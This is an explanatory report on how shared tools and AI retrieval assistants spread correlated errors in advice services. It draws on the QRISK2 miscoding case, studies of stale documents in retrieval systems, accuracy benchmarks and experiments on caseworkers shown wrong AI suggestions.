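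In April 2016 TPP, the company behind the SystmOne medical records software, found that its built-in version of the QRISK2 calculator had been misreading patients' records. Practices record diagnoses as codes, and QRISK2 and SystmOne used different sets of codes. According to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected*, TPP had left out some codes and matched others wrongly, so the calculator could be automatically filled in with an incomplete or incorrect medical history. A letter to practices, published by the GP magazine Pulse, warned that scores since 2009 might be inaccurate.

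The formula was sound. According to the same letter, doctors who cleared the form and typed in the patient's details themselves got an unaffected score, as did those who used QRISK2 online. A GP could have found the fault at any time by running an affected patient through both versions, but there was little reason to try. Because the score is a probability, a single case can't show that it is wrong. If a patient with an 8% risk has a heart attack, the doctor will reasonably conclude that the patient was among the 8 in 100 expected to have one.

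GP leaders told Pulse that pop-up messages had mentioned possible inaccuracies for some months, but GPs learned the scale of the problem only on 29 April. TPP asked them to stop using the calculator and later repaired it. Pulse reported that about 2,500 practices were due to receive lists of patients whose treatment might need to change, with around 20 names for each GP partner. Doctors had to review every affected patient, although TPP expected that they could do most of the reviews on paper and would need to see only a "handful" of patients again.

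The number of patients harmed is much less clear than the number affected. Up to 270,000 patients may have had a wrong score, but for many of them the correct score would have led to the same treatment. The MHRA, the British medicines regulator, described the overall risk to those affected as low. But some scores were too low and others too high, so some people at high risk may have gone without statins, while others may have taken them for years with little benefit.

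### Correlated error

The operators who misjudged the $600 credit and the GPs who trusted SystmOne made correlated errors, because the people in each group relied on the same source.

Suppose that 1,000 clients a year ask an organisation the same question. In the first version, each adviser answers from memory and has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. On average, 50 clients a year get the wrong answer. The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from that average, is √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 7, so there will be between 30 and 70 wrong answers in almost every year.

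In the second version, every adviser reads out the answer from the same tool, which has a 5% chance of being wrong on this question. The average is still 50 wrong answers a year, but there is a 95% chance that nobody is misadvised and a 5% chance that all 1,000 people are.

Real offices fall somewhere between complete independence (ρ = 0) and complete agreement (ρ = 1), where ρ is the correlation between any two advisers' errors. The standard deviation of the number of errors is √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95 × (1 + 999ρ)).

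| Correlation between advisers' errors | Average number misadvised | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 23 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 69 |
| 1 | 50 | 218 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between errors, which two colleagues might not notice, makes the spread ten times as wide as if the errors were independent.

How much an AI tool raises the correlation between errors depends on the kind of mistake. If the source document is stale, nearly everyone who asks will get the same outdated answer. If the tool misreads a good document, it may do so only for some wordings of the question, so the errors will be less uniform. Staff also reject some wrong answers, as a minority of the Los Angeles caseworkers did.

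#### The loss of disagreement

Even if the harm to each client is the same in both versions, the correlation matters, partly because independent errors are easier to discover. Suppose a client who has received a wrong answer rings again and reaches a different adviser. If advisers err independently, the second one has a 95% chance of giving the right answer, and the client learns that something is wrong. If they all use the same tool, the second adviser repeats the mistake and the client takes it as confirmation.

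Colleagues are also less likely to notice an error when they all rely on the same tool. If ten advisers with independent 5% error rates discuss the question, there is a 40% chance that at least one disagrees with the others, and somebody may then look up the rule. Ten advisers who all follow the tool will give the same answer, so no disagreement prompts them to check it. Turner anticipated this in his 1978 book, suggesting in a passage quoted in *Barry Turner* that organisations coordinate by getting decision-makers to agree that "they will all neglect the same kinds of consideration".

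Monitoring each employee's accuracy misses the same problem. If clients ask 100 different questions equally often and the tool gets five of them wrong, every adviser who follows it will score about 95%, and none will stand out as needing help. Yet everyone who asks one of those five questions will get a wrong answer. A manager would see the problem only by sorting the results by question, which Medicare's routine monitoring did not do.

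Errors by different staff were already correlated before AI. Medicare's operators shared scripts and training, and GAO found that call-centre staff without searchable databases relied heavily on their more experienced colleagues, who can also be wrong. A shared manual is therefore usually the fair comparison for an AI tool. Variety also has little value by itself. The provider lines had 13 sources for one question and little uniformity, and the audit found only five correct and complete answers to it in 75 calls.

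#### The case for a shared source

A shared source also has a large advantage, because one person can correct it for everyone. Reason makes the general point by distinguishing types of failure from tokens, the individual mistakes that a type produces. Correcting the type could remove a whole class of tokens, whereas chasing them one by one is futile. Standardisation can also prevent errors. AHRQ's *Latent Error (or Latent Condition)*, a definition from the US agency for healthcare quality, gives the example of a hospital with several kinds of infusion pump, where staff are more likely to program one wrongly.

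The size of the advantage depends on how quickly someone finds the error. Suppose the 1,000 clients arrive evenly through the year and the tool's answer, if wrong, is wrong from the first day. If someone corrects it after a tenth of the year, 100 clients have heard it. Since the tool has only a 5% chance of being wrong, the average number of clients misadvised falls from 50 to five. Independent errors can't all be corrected at once, so their average stays at 50. If nobody notices the tool's error, both averages are 50.

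On these assumptions, the shared source is never worse on average and can be ten times better. But it also removes the disagreement that would normally help people notice the error. One company could repair the SystmOne calculator for thousands of practices, but it had taken about seven years to find the fault.

Correcting the source may not be enough, because staff remember what they learned from the old version. After the consultants' calls in April 2004, CMS clarified the scripts and put the word "card" or "benefit" in their titles so that operators would stop confusing the two programmes. About three months later a few operators were still confusing them, so CMS revised the scripts again and arranged more training.

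### Why errors persist

#### Nobody owns the page

The person who wrote the outdated page in Amazon's wiki had probably moved on to other work by the time an engineer took advice based on it. Organisations often assign people to write pages but not to do the ongoing work of keeping them correct.

Reason attributes this neglect to a difference in feedback. Feedback about output is quick and clear, while feedback about safety is intermittent and mostly consists of nothing happening. A manager who introduces a retrieval assistant can see within a week that calls are shorter. Having someone reread 400 pages of guidance every quarter prevents mistakes, but at budget time nobody can point to the mistakes that didn't happen.

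After its telephone help line missed its accuracy goals in 2001, the US tax agency, the IRS, made individual call-centre managers accountable for particular tax topics. Within a year, according to GAO, accuracy rose from 79% to 85% on tax-law questions and from 88% to 91% on questions about individual returns. The IRS also retrained the staff who most needed it and required managers to certify them, so the figures don't show how much of the gain came from making managers accountable. The managers were responsible for what staff knew about a topic, which is a slightly different job from keeping a document up to date.

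Even an organisation that writes a correction may put it in the wrong place. CMS hired consultants to write articles explaining new Medicare policies in plainer language. But the articles had no electronic links to the policies, and nothing on the policies mentioned the articles. An employee who found a confusing policy had no easy way to discover the article explaining it, and a search tool would have had to find both and connect them.

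#### Corrections do not reach earlier clients

Updating a page protects future callers but does not help those who have already received the wrong answer. To help them, the organisation has to identify them, contact them and undo the consequences, and each of these steps can fail.

QRISK2 was a favourable case, because the scores were in patients' medical records and TPP could produce lists of names. Even so, Pulse reported that the lists went back only to October 2015, although some of the faults dated from 2009. The Low Carb Diabetic (2016), a blog, reproduces an August press report in which senior health officials say that around half of practices had not looked at the lists. A reposted news story is weak evidence for the figure, but the claim is plausible because the extra work fell on practices that were already busy.

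An advice line has a harder time finding the people it misinformed. The woman who did not claim her benefit may not have given her name, and the adviser may not have recorded the savings limit. Medicare's patient line handled over nine million calls in the six months after Congress passed its drug law, and an operator who explained the $600 credit wrongly would have had little chance of finding the caller again.

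An internal AI tool could make errors easier to trace than a manual does. A retrieval assistant can log every question, every answer and the document behind it, whereas a manual keeps no record of who consulted it. If the organisation links those logs to its case files, then when it corrects a page it can list the clients whose advisers saw the old version. For this to work, it has to keep the logs long enough, have a lawful reason to hold them, and give someone time to call those clients.

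#### AI-written text becomes a source

An AI tool can also make an error harder to remove when staff save its answers in the documents it searches. Suppose that in January the charity's assistant gives an adviser the old savings limit, and the adviser pastes the answer into a shared file of common questions. In March a colleague corrects the original page. In May another adviser asks about savings, and the assistant, which also searches the shared file, finds both figures. The copy may well rank higher because it answers the same question directly, while the official page is long and mentions savings in its ninth paragraph. The copy may also have a later date than the rule it misstates.

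Once an answer has been copied, the shared source loses its great advantage, that one correction serves everyone. Somebody has to find every copy, and the copies may be worded differently. Copies can also look like independent evidence. An adviser who checks the assistant's answer against the file will find that the two agree, even though the file is based only on an earlier answer from the same assistant. This fits Reason's scheme, in which a token at one level can become a type at the next and cause further mistakes.

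People copied errors from one document to another before AI, and Medicare's staff had many incomplete sources to copy from. AI makes the copying quicker and tends to hide where the text came from, because a pasted answer reads like any other office writing. If West Midlands Police had later given its officers a retrieval assistant that searched old reports, an officer asking about Maccabi's previous visits could have received the football match Copilot had invented, with a police document cited as the source.

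That example is hypothetical. None of the incidents in the previous section shows the whole loop, from an AI answer to a filed document to a second AI answer that harmed someone, and an outsider would find one very hard to detect. How often it happens is unknown.

The bank of vetted answers under discussion for Caddy would also store AI-written text for reuse, but the charity could control it. Each entry could carry the name of the supervisor who approved it, the approval date and a link to the source page. If that page changed, the system would withdraw the answer until someone had checked it again. An answer that an adviser has pasted into a case note has none of these safeguards. The simplest precaution is to keep case notes out of the assistant's search.

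## Tests of the tools by themselves

A retrieval assistant that never searches case notes can still make errors at several steps between receiving a question and answering it. Researchers can examine these errors closely by keeping the question the same, changing one document and checking whether the answer changes.

### How a retrieval assistant produces an answer

This design is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *Towards a rigorous evaluation of RAG systems* (2025) describes Alban, a company's internal assistant. Alban first cuts the company's documents, from Word files to slides, into short passages. An embedding model converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a database stores the lists. When an employee asks a question, Alban rewords it, converts it in the same way and picks the 15 passages whose numbers are closest to the question's.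 A language model then writes an answer from those passages and cites them.

The fault may already lie in the document collection, because a rule is missing, a page is out of date or two pages contradict each other. Nava, an American company that works on public services, built the benefits chatbot that inspired the Los Angeles experiment. According to Nava's *Building a trustworthy AI chatbot*, the chatbot draws only on official documents that caseworkers already learn from. That stops a Californian client from getting Texan rules, but it doesn't keep the documents current. Nava's screenshot of the feedback form shows the comment "policy is out-of-date".

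Cutting up the documents can separate a rule from its exception. The search can then pick a passage that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) uses a test collection of about 500,000 AI-written documents from an imaginary company. When questions shared a fair number of words with the right document, a keyword search found that document 78% of the time, and the model answered 79% of the questions correctly. When questions described similar things in a roundabout way, the figures fell to 43% and 45%. An embedding search, which should cope better with rewording, found only 25% of the documents for the roundabout questions. New employees probably ask many roundabout questions, because they haven't learned the official terms yet.

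Even with the right passages, the language model may leave out a condition, answer a question the passages don't cover, or cite a passage that doesn't support its claim. Nava guards against invented quotations by having the model give only the document and paragraph numbers, which ordinary software uses to copy the text from the source. The caseworker therefore sees a genuine quotation, but it may not support the summary above it, or it may come from an outdated page.

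### One question, three faults

Suppose an adviser asks the assistant whether a 67-year-old client who receives Social Security can deduct taxi fares to hospital appointments. In the food-stamp programme, deductions reduce the income counted against a household, so missing one can mean a smaller benefit. The answer should be yes, because California's rules let such a client deduct the cost of travel to medical appointments, though not an adult under 60 without a legally recognised disability. Gosciak and colleagues put a similar question to caseworkers. The handbook in the example below is invented.

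- **A lost exception.** The handbook gives the general rule that clients can't deduct medical expenses, and puts the exception for older and disabled people under the next heading. The software cuts the page between the two headings and the search returns only the general rule. The assistant answers no and quotes the handbook accurately.
- **A stale page.** The search finds the exception along with last year's instructions, which demanded a receipt for every journey. The office now accepts a signed list of journeys. The assistant answers yes, with receipts. The client has thrown the receipts away, so the adviser drops the claim.
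- **A missing answer.** The handbook covers bus fares and mileage but has nothing on taxis. The assistant should report this, so that the adviser can ring the benefits office. Instead it treats the silence as a refusal and answers no.

The client loses the same deduction each time, but each fault needs a different repair. The first requires splitting documents better, the second removing a page, and the third either making the assistant decline more readily or adding a paragraph about taxis. A test that marks only the final answer would record the same failure for all three.

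### Why old documents are hard to filter out

*Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". A search based on similarity can't tell the two versions apart because both are about equally similar to a question about the deadline.

*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a search engine returned outdated passages, using facts that had changed between monthly versions of Wikipedia. The top five results included a current passage for 87% of questions and an outdated one for 88%. Favouring newer pages cut the outdated figure to 50%, but also cut the current figure to 70%.

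They then tested what a model does with such a mixture. With one current passage and two irrelevant ones, Llama 3.1 70B answered 93% of questions correctly and 4% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. When an outdated passage replaced one of the irrelevant ones, correct answers fell to 81% and wrong ones rose to 14%. The model had the current date, the date of each passage and an instruction to prefer the latest information. Putting the newest passage first improved this model's results but made those of a smaller one, Qwen 2.5 7B, much worse, so an organisation that switches models can't assume its old settings will still work. Both models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

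#### When a document overrides a correct answer

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, examined a worse case, in which the model would have been right without the document. They collected 317 reversals of official rules or advice in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. One was the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies. The researchers first asked a model each question without any documents and kept the questions it got right. Then they asked those questions again with one outdated document.

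With no instruction to trust the document, a Llama model abandoned 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model 37%. When told to follow the document if it conflicted with their training, they abandoned 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, got at least 92% of the questions right unaided, but one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. These trials are harsher than most real searches because the model saw only the old version, but they do match the case of an organisation that never wrote an updated version.

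The result is a problem for designers of internal tools. Nava instructs its chatbot to answer only from the official documents and otherwise to say it doesn't know. This is a sensible way to reduce invented answers, but it closely resembles the instruction that doubled the failure rate in the experiment. If the advice charity's assistant had the same instruction, it would give last year's savings limit from the charity's page even if its model had learned the new one.

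#### Publication dates and expiry dates

Ahmed and colleagues also looked for a remedy. For 50 of the reversals, they showed the models the same old document twice and changed only the date of the question, so that the document was valid the first time and superseded the second. The models could see both dates but seldom changed their answers. If the prompt also specified when the old rule stopped applying, Qwen 2.5 72B switched correctly in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1 70B switched in 47 when the information came in a sentence and in all 50 when it came in a small table. Smaller models improved less.

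A page marked "replaced on 1 April" is therefore much safer than one marked "last updated in March". But somebody has to notice the rule change before anyone can add the label, and the organisation could usually just delete the page then. Expiry labels are most useful when the old rule has to stay available, for example because advisers still handle claims for last year.

Labels can also guide the search. *LayerRAG-Bench* (Shams, 2026) used 80 made-up company policies, each in a current and a superseded version. A search that used each document's status and year put the right one first for 90% of questions, compared with 48% without that information and 55% with corrupted labels. When Shams gave models only the superseded policies, fewer than 1% of trials produced a wrong answer that the documents supported, because the models mostly gave no usable answer. That is far better than the results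 of Ahmed and colleagues, possibly because these policies carried status labels, which real wikis rarely apply so consistently.

A common measure of a search tool is how often it puts the right passage first, but a tool could do well on this measure and still return outdated passages that lead the model to wrong answers. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) compared two ways of managing an AI agent's stored facts, one of which kept every old version. Both put the same statement first for every test question, yet when the statements carried no dates, the accuracy of the final answers differed by about 30 percentage points with one model and 66 with another. Counting the outdated statements in the top five results did rank the two methods correctly. The study tested agent memory rather than a staff handbook, but the same thing can happen whenever old and new pages reach the model together.

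People can also plant false documents on purpose, so an organisation needs to control who can edit the collection.

### Recent accuracy scores

The most relevant published scores come from benefits advice and government guidance. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, is public rather than internal, but it answers from the same kind of guidance that advisers use. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the chatbot's accuracy rose from 76% to 90% over successive versions. The table compares this test with three others.

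| Tool and tester | Questions | What the score counts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nava's chatbot (Gosciak and colleagues) | California food-stamp rules, multiple choice | Right option chosen | 85% |
| The same chatbot | 89 of those questions, without options | Right answer in its own words | 76% |
| GOV.UK Chat (Government Digital Service) | Government services | Answers that meet every standard for published guidance | 90% |
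| Best model on Public Benefits Bench (Vals AI) | 230 food-stamp scenarios | Expert criteria met, about seven per question | 77% |
| Best search method in EnterpriseRAG-Bench (Sun and colleagues) | 500 questions about an imaginary company | Answers that agree with a reference answer | 69% |

These percentages count different things, so the table can't rank the tools.

Nava's chatbot scored 76% without answer options, nine points lower than when it chose from four options on the same questions. The lower score is more realistic because staff don't supply possible answers when they ask something. Gosciak and colleagues estimate that the chatbot would have scored 76% to 82% on the sets of 45 multiple-choice questions that caseworkers took in the experiment.

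GOV.UK Chat's inaccurate answers often covered only part of the question. The chatbot answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure covers only the answers it gives, then out of 100 such questions about 79 get an accurate answer, nine get an inaccurate one and 12 get none. In an office, the unanswered questions would take up some of an adviser's time, and the inaccurate answers could harm a client.

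Public Benefits Bench tests general-purpose models with access to the public web, so it can't show how an assistant with an agency's own manuals would do. In tests published in June 2026, models did much better when they could ask follow-up questions than when they had to answer a single message, which is what happens when an adviser types one short question and reads out the reply. Models answering a single message met 28% of the criteria on average, or 33% with web search. Models that could ask follow-up questions met 53%, or 58% with web search.

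The models did worst on matters such as local office procedures and recent rule changes, which an experienced adviser is likely to look up. An internal tool has an advantage with local procedures, because agencies often don't publish them, but for recent changes that's true only if someone has updated the manual.

An AI model grades the answers in Public Benefits Bench. In a trial, it agreed with human experts on 81% of the criteria. It failed 15 criteria that the experts passed and passed seven that the experts failed, so the published scores may be slightly low.

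### Answering without evidence

An assistant that finds nothing relevant should report that. Whether it does depends partly on the underlying model, and leading models differ. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) asks models factual questions without giving them documents. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly, and is the share of those that it answered wrongly rather than partially or not at all. In autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon had 11%.

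Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model, answered 68% of the questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 46, so it was wrong on about 22% of all questions, or roughly two-thirds of those it didn't get right. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the equivalent figure was 11% and the net score was 54. These figures imply that it was right on about 59% of all questions and wrong on about 5%. An organisation that chose Claude over Gemini would get more right answers, but also more than four times as many wrong ones.

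A retrieval assistant should guess less than this, because it has passages to work from and instructions to stick to them. In the test by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.4 recognised all 20 questions that the documents couldn't answer, with all three search methods. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. A system that wrongly answered 14% of such questions would still get a perfect score about one time in 20. The taxi question may also be harder than these, since the handbook covers every part of it except the taxi.

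### Legal research tools

Lawyers were among the first professionals to use retrieval assistants for serious work, and some sellers promised them citations free of hallucination. *Hallucination-Free* (2025), a Stanford study, found that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, which was better than GPT-4 without a legal database.

Those figures are now out of date. A newer test, Vals AI's *VLAIR*, put 200 US legal research questions to ChatGPT, three specialist products and a group of lawyers. Accuracy counted for half the marks, and supporting citations and clarity made up the rest. According to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), the four AI products scored within four points of each other and beat the lawyers on accuracy.

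The new test did not re-examine the products in the old one. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were absent and that the research took place in July 2025, so it is already dated too. The new test gives good reason to think that legal tools in general have improved, but doesn't show how much the LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters tools have. Its comparison with lawyers is still valuable, because few tests of benefits tools include the staff who would otherwise do the work.

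### What an accuracy score leaves out

An accuracy score counts all errors equally, although employees catch some of them. A caseworker in Los Angeles will probably notice an answer that refers to a Texas form, but may miss one that gives last year's income limit, because it looks much like this year's. The Los Angeles experiment showed that caseworkers often follow wrong answers, but how often probably depends on the kind of mistake.

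A tool that is more accurate when tested by itself can still lead to more uncaught errors. Suppose one tool gives 100 wrong answers in 1,000, and staff catch 80 of them because most are obviously absurd. A second tool gives 50 wrong answers in 1,000, but they are plausible and staff catch only ten. Staff miss 20 errors from the first tool and 40 from the second, although the second is 95% accurate and the first 90%.

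Errors also differ in their consequences. Vals AI hopes to classify its questions by what is at stake, since a wrong belief about eligibility harms a client far more than an unanswered question about office hours, but at present each criterion counts the same. In a published example, a model was asked how long unused food-stamp money in Missouri stays on a payment card after eligibility ends. States can count nine months from the client's last use of the card or from each deposit. The model couldn't establish which method Missouri used, partly because the state's internal policy memos are behind a password. It advised spending each deposit within nine months, which is safe under both methods. The answer met three of the five criteria and scored 60%, although a client who followed the advice would have lost nothing. An answer that failed only the criterion for the deadline could score 80%.

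Finally, the test questions may not resemble the ones staff ask. Gosciak and colleagues based their hard questions on common errors in food-stamp cases, and caseworkers reported that about half of them reflected day-to-day situations with clients. A tool might do better on routine questions, but staff need less help with those, so a score on hard questions may reflect real use better than it seems to. Government Digital Service avoided this problem for a public chatbot by reviewing answers to 1,338 questions from people using its app. Advisers, however, word their questions differently from the public and may leave out a fact about the client that turns out to matter.

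Benchmarks usually count each question once, while clients ask some questions far more often than others. If a tool's only serious error is on a question that a third of clients ask, that error will lower its score on a test of 500 equally weighted questions by 0.2 percentage points.

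## Experiments on staff who are shown wrong answers

Staff catch some of a tool's mistakes and miss others, and tests of the tool alone can't show which. In a *seeded-error test*, researchers mix answers they know to be wrong with right ones, show them to staff, and count how many of the wrong answers the staff catch. If another group answers the same questions without the tool, the researchers can also allow for the mistakes that staff would have made anyway.

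### The Los Angeles caseworkers

The Los Angeles experiment by Gosciak and colleagues comes closest to the conditions of an advice office with an internal tool. Its 125 caseworkers came from more than 30 nonprofit organisations and had about four years of experience on average. They help clients with many programmes besides food stamps, and nearly half said that at least once a week they got a question they couldn't answer. A third had taken part in Nava's chatbot pilot.

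Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions between May and July 2025. The researchers randomly chose 31 caseworkers to work alone. The other 94 saw a suggestion beside every question. The suggestions appeared gradually, as though a chatbot were typing them, but the researchers had prepared them beforehand by having two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, produce answers to each question. With help from food-stamp experts, they picked the most helpful right answer and, if the models had produced usable wrong ones, the most plausible of those. By varying the mix of right and wrong suggestions, they created ten versions of the tool, with accuracy ranging from 53% (21 wrong suggestions out of 45) to 100%.

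| Accuracy of the tool | Caseworkers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

More accurate tools helped caseworkers a lot, but improvements beyond about 80% tool accuracy helped little. Caseworkers with the best tools scored 76%, although they could have scored about 96% or more by agreeing with every suggestion.

Wrong suggestions made caseworkers less accurate on the 35 questions for which some participants saw one. Caseworkers without the tool got most of these questions wrong, so those with it couldn't have caught every mistake from memory. But they caught only about half as many as their own knowledge should have allowed.

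Inattention does not seem to explain why wrong suggestions lowered accuracy on the easy questions, the third that unaided caseworkers answered most accurately. The experiment included a question designed to check whether participants were reading carefully, and 37% failed it. Among those who passed, a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy on the easy questions from 79% to 24%, compared with a fall from 75% to 30% for the whole group.

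A human adviser should also be well placed to notice when an answer doesn't fit the client. Each question came with a card giving the client's age, disability status and other details, and in four of the 45 questions those details determined the right answer. Caseworkers working alone got 33% of those right, while those who saw a wrong suggestion got 7%. Both percentages are based on only those four questions.

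#### Judging the tool

The caseworkers couldn't tell a good tool from a bad one. Afterwards they estimated how often the tool's suggestions had been right, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.04 with its actual accuracy, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They also didn't agree significantly more often with the good tools than with the bad ones.

How often a caseworker had accepted earlier suggestions was a much better guide to whether they would accept the next one. Reliance therefore looks more like a personal habit than a judgement about the particular answer. *The Decision to Verify* describes a similar split among 199 people recruited online, some of whom checked a chatbot's answers whatever the question, while others trusted it by default.

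Caseworkers took about 37 seconds per question with the tool and 38 without it. Reading a suggestion takes a few seconds, so they probably spent less time thinking about the question itself when they had the tool.

Following the tool was reasonable, because even the worst version was right 53% of the time, slightly more often than the average caseworker working without it. Someone who can't tell such a tool's right answers from its wrong ones will usually score best by accepting them all, and caseworkers who thought more highly of the tool scored higher. Telling staff to be more sceptical would therefore lower their accuracy, unless they mainly doubted the wrong answers.

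Gosciak and colleagues conclude that, as tools improve, unused right answers are a much larger problem than wrong answers that staff follow. Their figures support this. In the earlier example of 100 questions and a tool that is right on 80, staff would leave about 22 right answers unused, while the tool's mistakes would lead them to abandon only about four right answers of their own. But a client whose adviser ignores the tool's right answer is usually no worse off than if the office had never bought the tool, whereas abandoning a right answer for the tool's wrong one harms the client because of the tool.

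### The accuracy at which a tool starts to help

These results make it possible to estimate how accurate a tool must be before staff do better with it than without it. Let *U* be the accuracy of unaided staff, *R* their accuracy when they see a right suggestion and *W* their accuracy when they see a wrong one. If the tool is right on a share *a* of the questions, staff who use it will average *aR* + (1 − *a*)*W*. That equals *U* when

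*a* = (*U* − *W*) ÷ (*R* − *W*)

The fraction is what staff lose from a wrong suggestion, divided by the sum of that loss and what they gain from a right one.

| Questions | Unaided (*U*) | Wrong suggestion (*W*) | Right suggestion (*R*) | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38.0% | 18.5% | 72.9% | 36% |
| 4 easy | 75.0% | 29.7% | 85.4% | 81% |
| 11 medium | 53.9% | 22.2% | 79.1% | 56% |
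| 20 hard | 22.4% | 13.2% | 67.7% | 17% |

(The paper's text gives the overall loss from a wrong suggestion as 18 points, but its figures and regression table put it at 19.5.)

Almost any tool helps staff on hard questions, because they would get few right without it and so have few right answers that it could lead them to change. But even a tool that is right four times out of five doesn't help them on easy questions, most of which they would have got right anyway.

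Most offices handle a mixture of easy and hard questions. Suppose staff answer 700 easy questions and 300 hard ones with a tool that is right 80% of the time on both kinds. They would get about 592 right without the tool and about 690 with it. The whole gain comes from the hard questions, where right answers rise from about 67 to about 170. On the easy ones, the total barely moves, from 525 to about 520, but different clients get the right answers. Of the 140 easy questions the tool gets wrong, staff would answer 105 correctly on their own but only about 42 with the tool. So about 63 clients get a wrong answer to an easy question that staff would have answered correctly without it.

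The 81% figure for easy questions is the least certain because it is based on only four questions. The gain from a right suggestion on those questions was also too small to distinguish statistically from zero. If the true gain were zero, the break-even accuracy would be 100%, and any tool that made mistakes would do harm on easy questions.

The comparison also has to use the tool's accuracy on the same kind of question, and tools are probably more accurate on easy ones. About 30 of the study's 89 questions were easy, and the researchers used a wrong suggestion for only four of them, probably because the models seldom got them wrong. An outdated document can make a tool wrong on easy questions too. For example, an experienced adviser may find a question about the savings limit easy, but a retrieval assistant that draws on last year's page can get it wrong for every client who asks.

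#### If staff learn how good the tool is

The calculation assumes that staff rely on a tool to the same extent whatever its accuracy. This held fairly well in the experiment, since agreement barely varied between good and bad tools. But nobody told the caseworkers which suggestions had been wrong, and people who get such feedback react to it.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 American adults watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them. Each participant then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five.

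People trusted the tool only slightly less when it failed more often. A participant who cared only about the expected payout would bid 27 cents for a 54% chance of the reward and 21 cents for a 42% chance. By that rough measure, expectations fell by 12 percentage points when the tool's success rate fell by 40. The bids also reflect other things, such as participants' doubts about their ability to write instructions for the tool.

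However, a general loss of trust wouldn't change the break-even accuracy. Suppose staff hear that a tool is poor and start ignoring half of its suggestions at random. They lose half as much from the wrong ones and gain half as much from the right ones. The break-even accuracy falls only if staff get better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. Most advisers have little chance to learn this on the job, because a client who gets a wrong answer seldom rings back to report it.

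### Law students who caught most of the mistakes

Reviewers did considerably better in an experiment on default judgments, which courts issue when the person being sued doesn't respond. Defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases at the Los Angeles court involved, so the rest depend on court staff to notice defects in a creditor's claim. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant that checks a case file against seven legal requirements. For each requirement, it recommends an answer and shows the supporting passages from the file.

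The researchers gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and 12 real cases each, and randomly chose which students had the assistant. Students working alone judged about 88% of the requirements correctly. Those with the assistant judged about 94% correctly and spent 26% less time on each requirement. Unlike the caseworkers with accurate tools, these students did at least as well as the tool alone, which was right on about 93% of the requirements.

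The assistance would probably have benefited the absent defendants. In 18 of the reviews, the creditor had asked for too much. Assisted students noticed this 17 times and unaided students 11 times. In another 11 reviews, a defect should have stopped the judgment. Assisted students rejected nine of those claims and unaided students rejected eight, a difference too small to mean much.

Students who had the assistant corrected most of its mistakes, but on the requirements it had judged wrongly, they tended to do slightly worse than students who had not seen its recommendation. Some overreliance remained, but the harm from it was much smaller than the gains from correct recommendations.

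Several differences could explain why the students resisted wrong advice better than the caseworkers did. The students saw mistakes the assistant had actually made, whereas Gosciak and colleagues showed the caseworkers the most plausible wrong answers they could find. The students had also just received training and had a checklist. Above all, they could settle each question by reading the file, while the caseworkers could check the suggestion only against memory.

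A case file is also a better check than a page of guidance from a benefits manual, which may be out of date. A quotation from a creditor's documents establishes what the creditor stated.

### Which remedies help staff tell right from wrong

Developers usually try to reduce overreliance by changing what the screen shows, for example by adding links, warnings or confidence scores. A useful change helps staff reject wrong answers without making them reject right ones, so a fair test measures the two effects separately.

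#### Evidence without a verdict

The most encouraging result comes from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues asked paid online workers to judge whether sentences written by Google's AI models were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers showed different parts of this output to different groups, averaging 72 people each, while one group worked without help. They focused on 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident and its verdict was right only 60.5% of the time.

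Participants who saw only the search results and quotations did best overall. When the hidden verdict was right, they judged 79% of sentences correctly, compared with 71% for people working alone. When it was wrong, they scored 64%, compared with about 62%, a difference that could easily be chance. By the break-even formula, even a poor fact-checker would have been worth having, because the evidence helped when the verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

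In a familiar pattern, adding the reasoning and the verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right but lowered it significantly below the unaided level when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out.

An office could copy the better design by having its assistant show the relevant passages and leave the adviser to work out the answer. Staff would lose some of the convenience they wanted from the tool. The design would also not help if the passages were out of date. Jain and colleagues suggest that their evidence may often have been sound even when the fact-checker drew the wrong conclusion from it, whereas a tool using an outdated document may reason perfectly from wrong evidence.

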